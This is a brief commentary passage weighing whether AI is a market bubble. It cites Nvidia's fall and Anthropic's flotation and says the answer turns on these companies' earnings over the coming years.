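Nvidia's fall could be the end of a bubble or an overreaction, and Anthropic's successful flotation could mean that the company is valuable or that investors are still paying too much. Whether AI is a bubble depends on how much these companies earn over the next several years.
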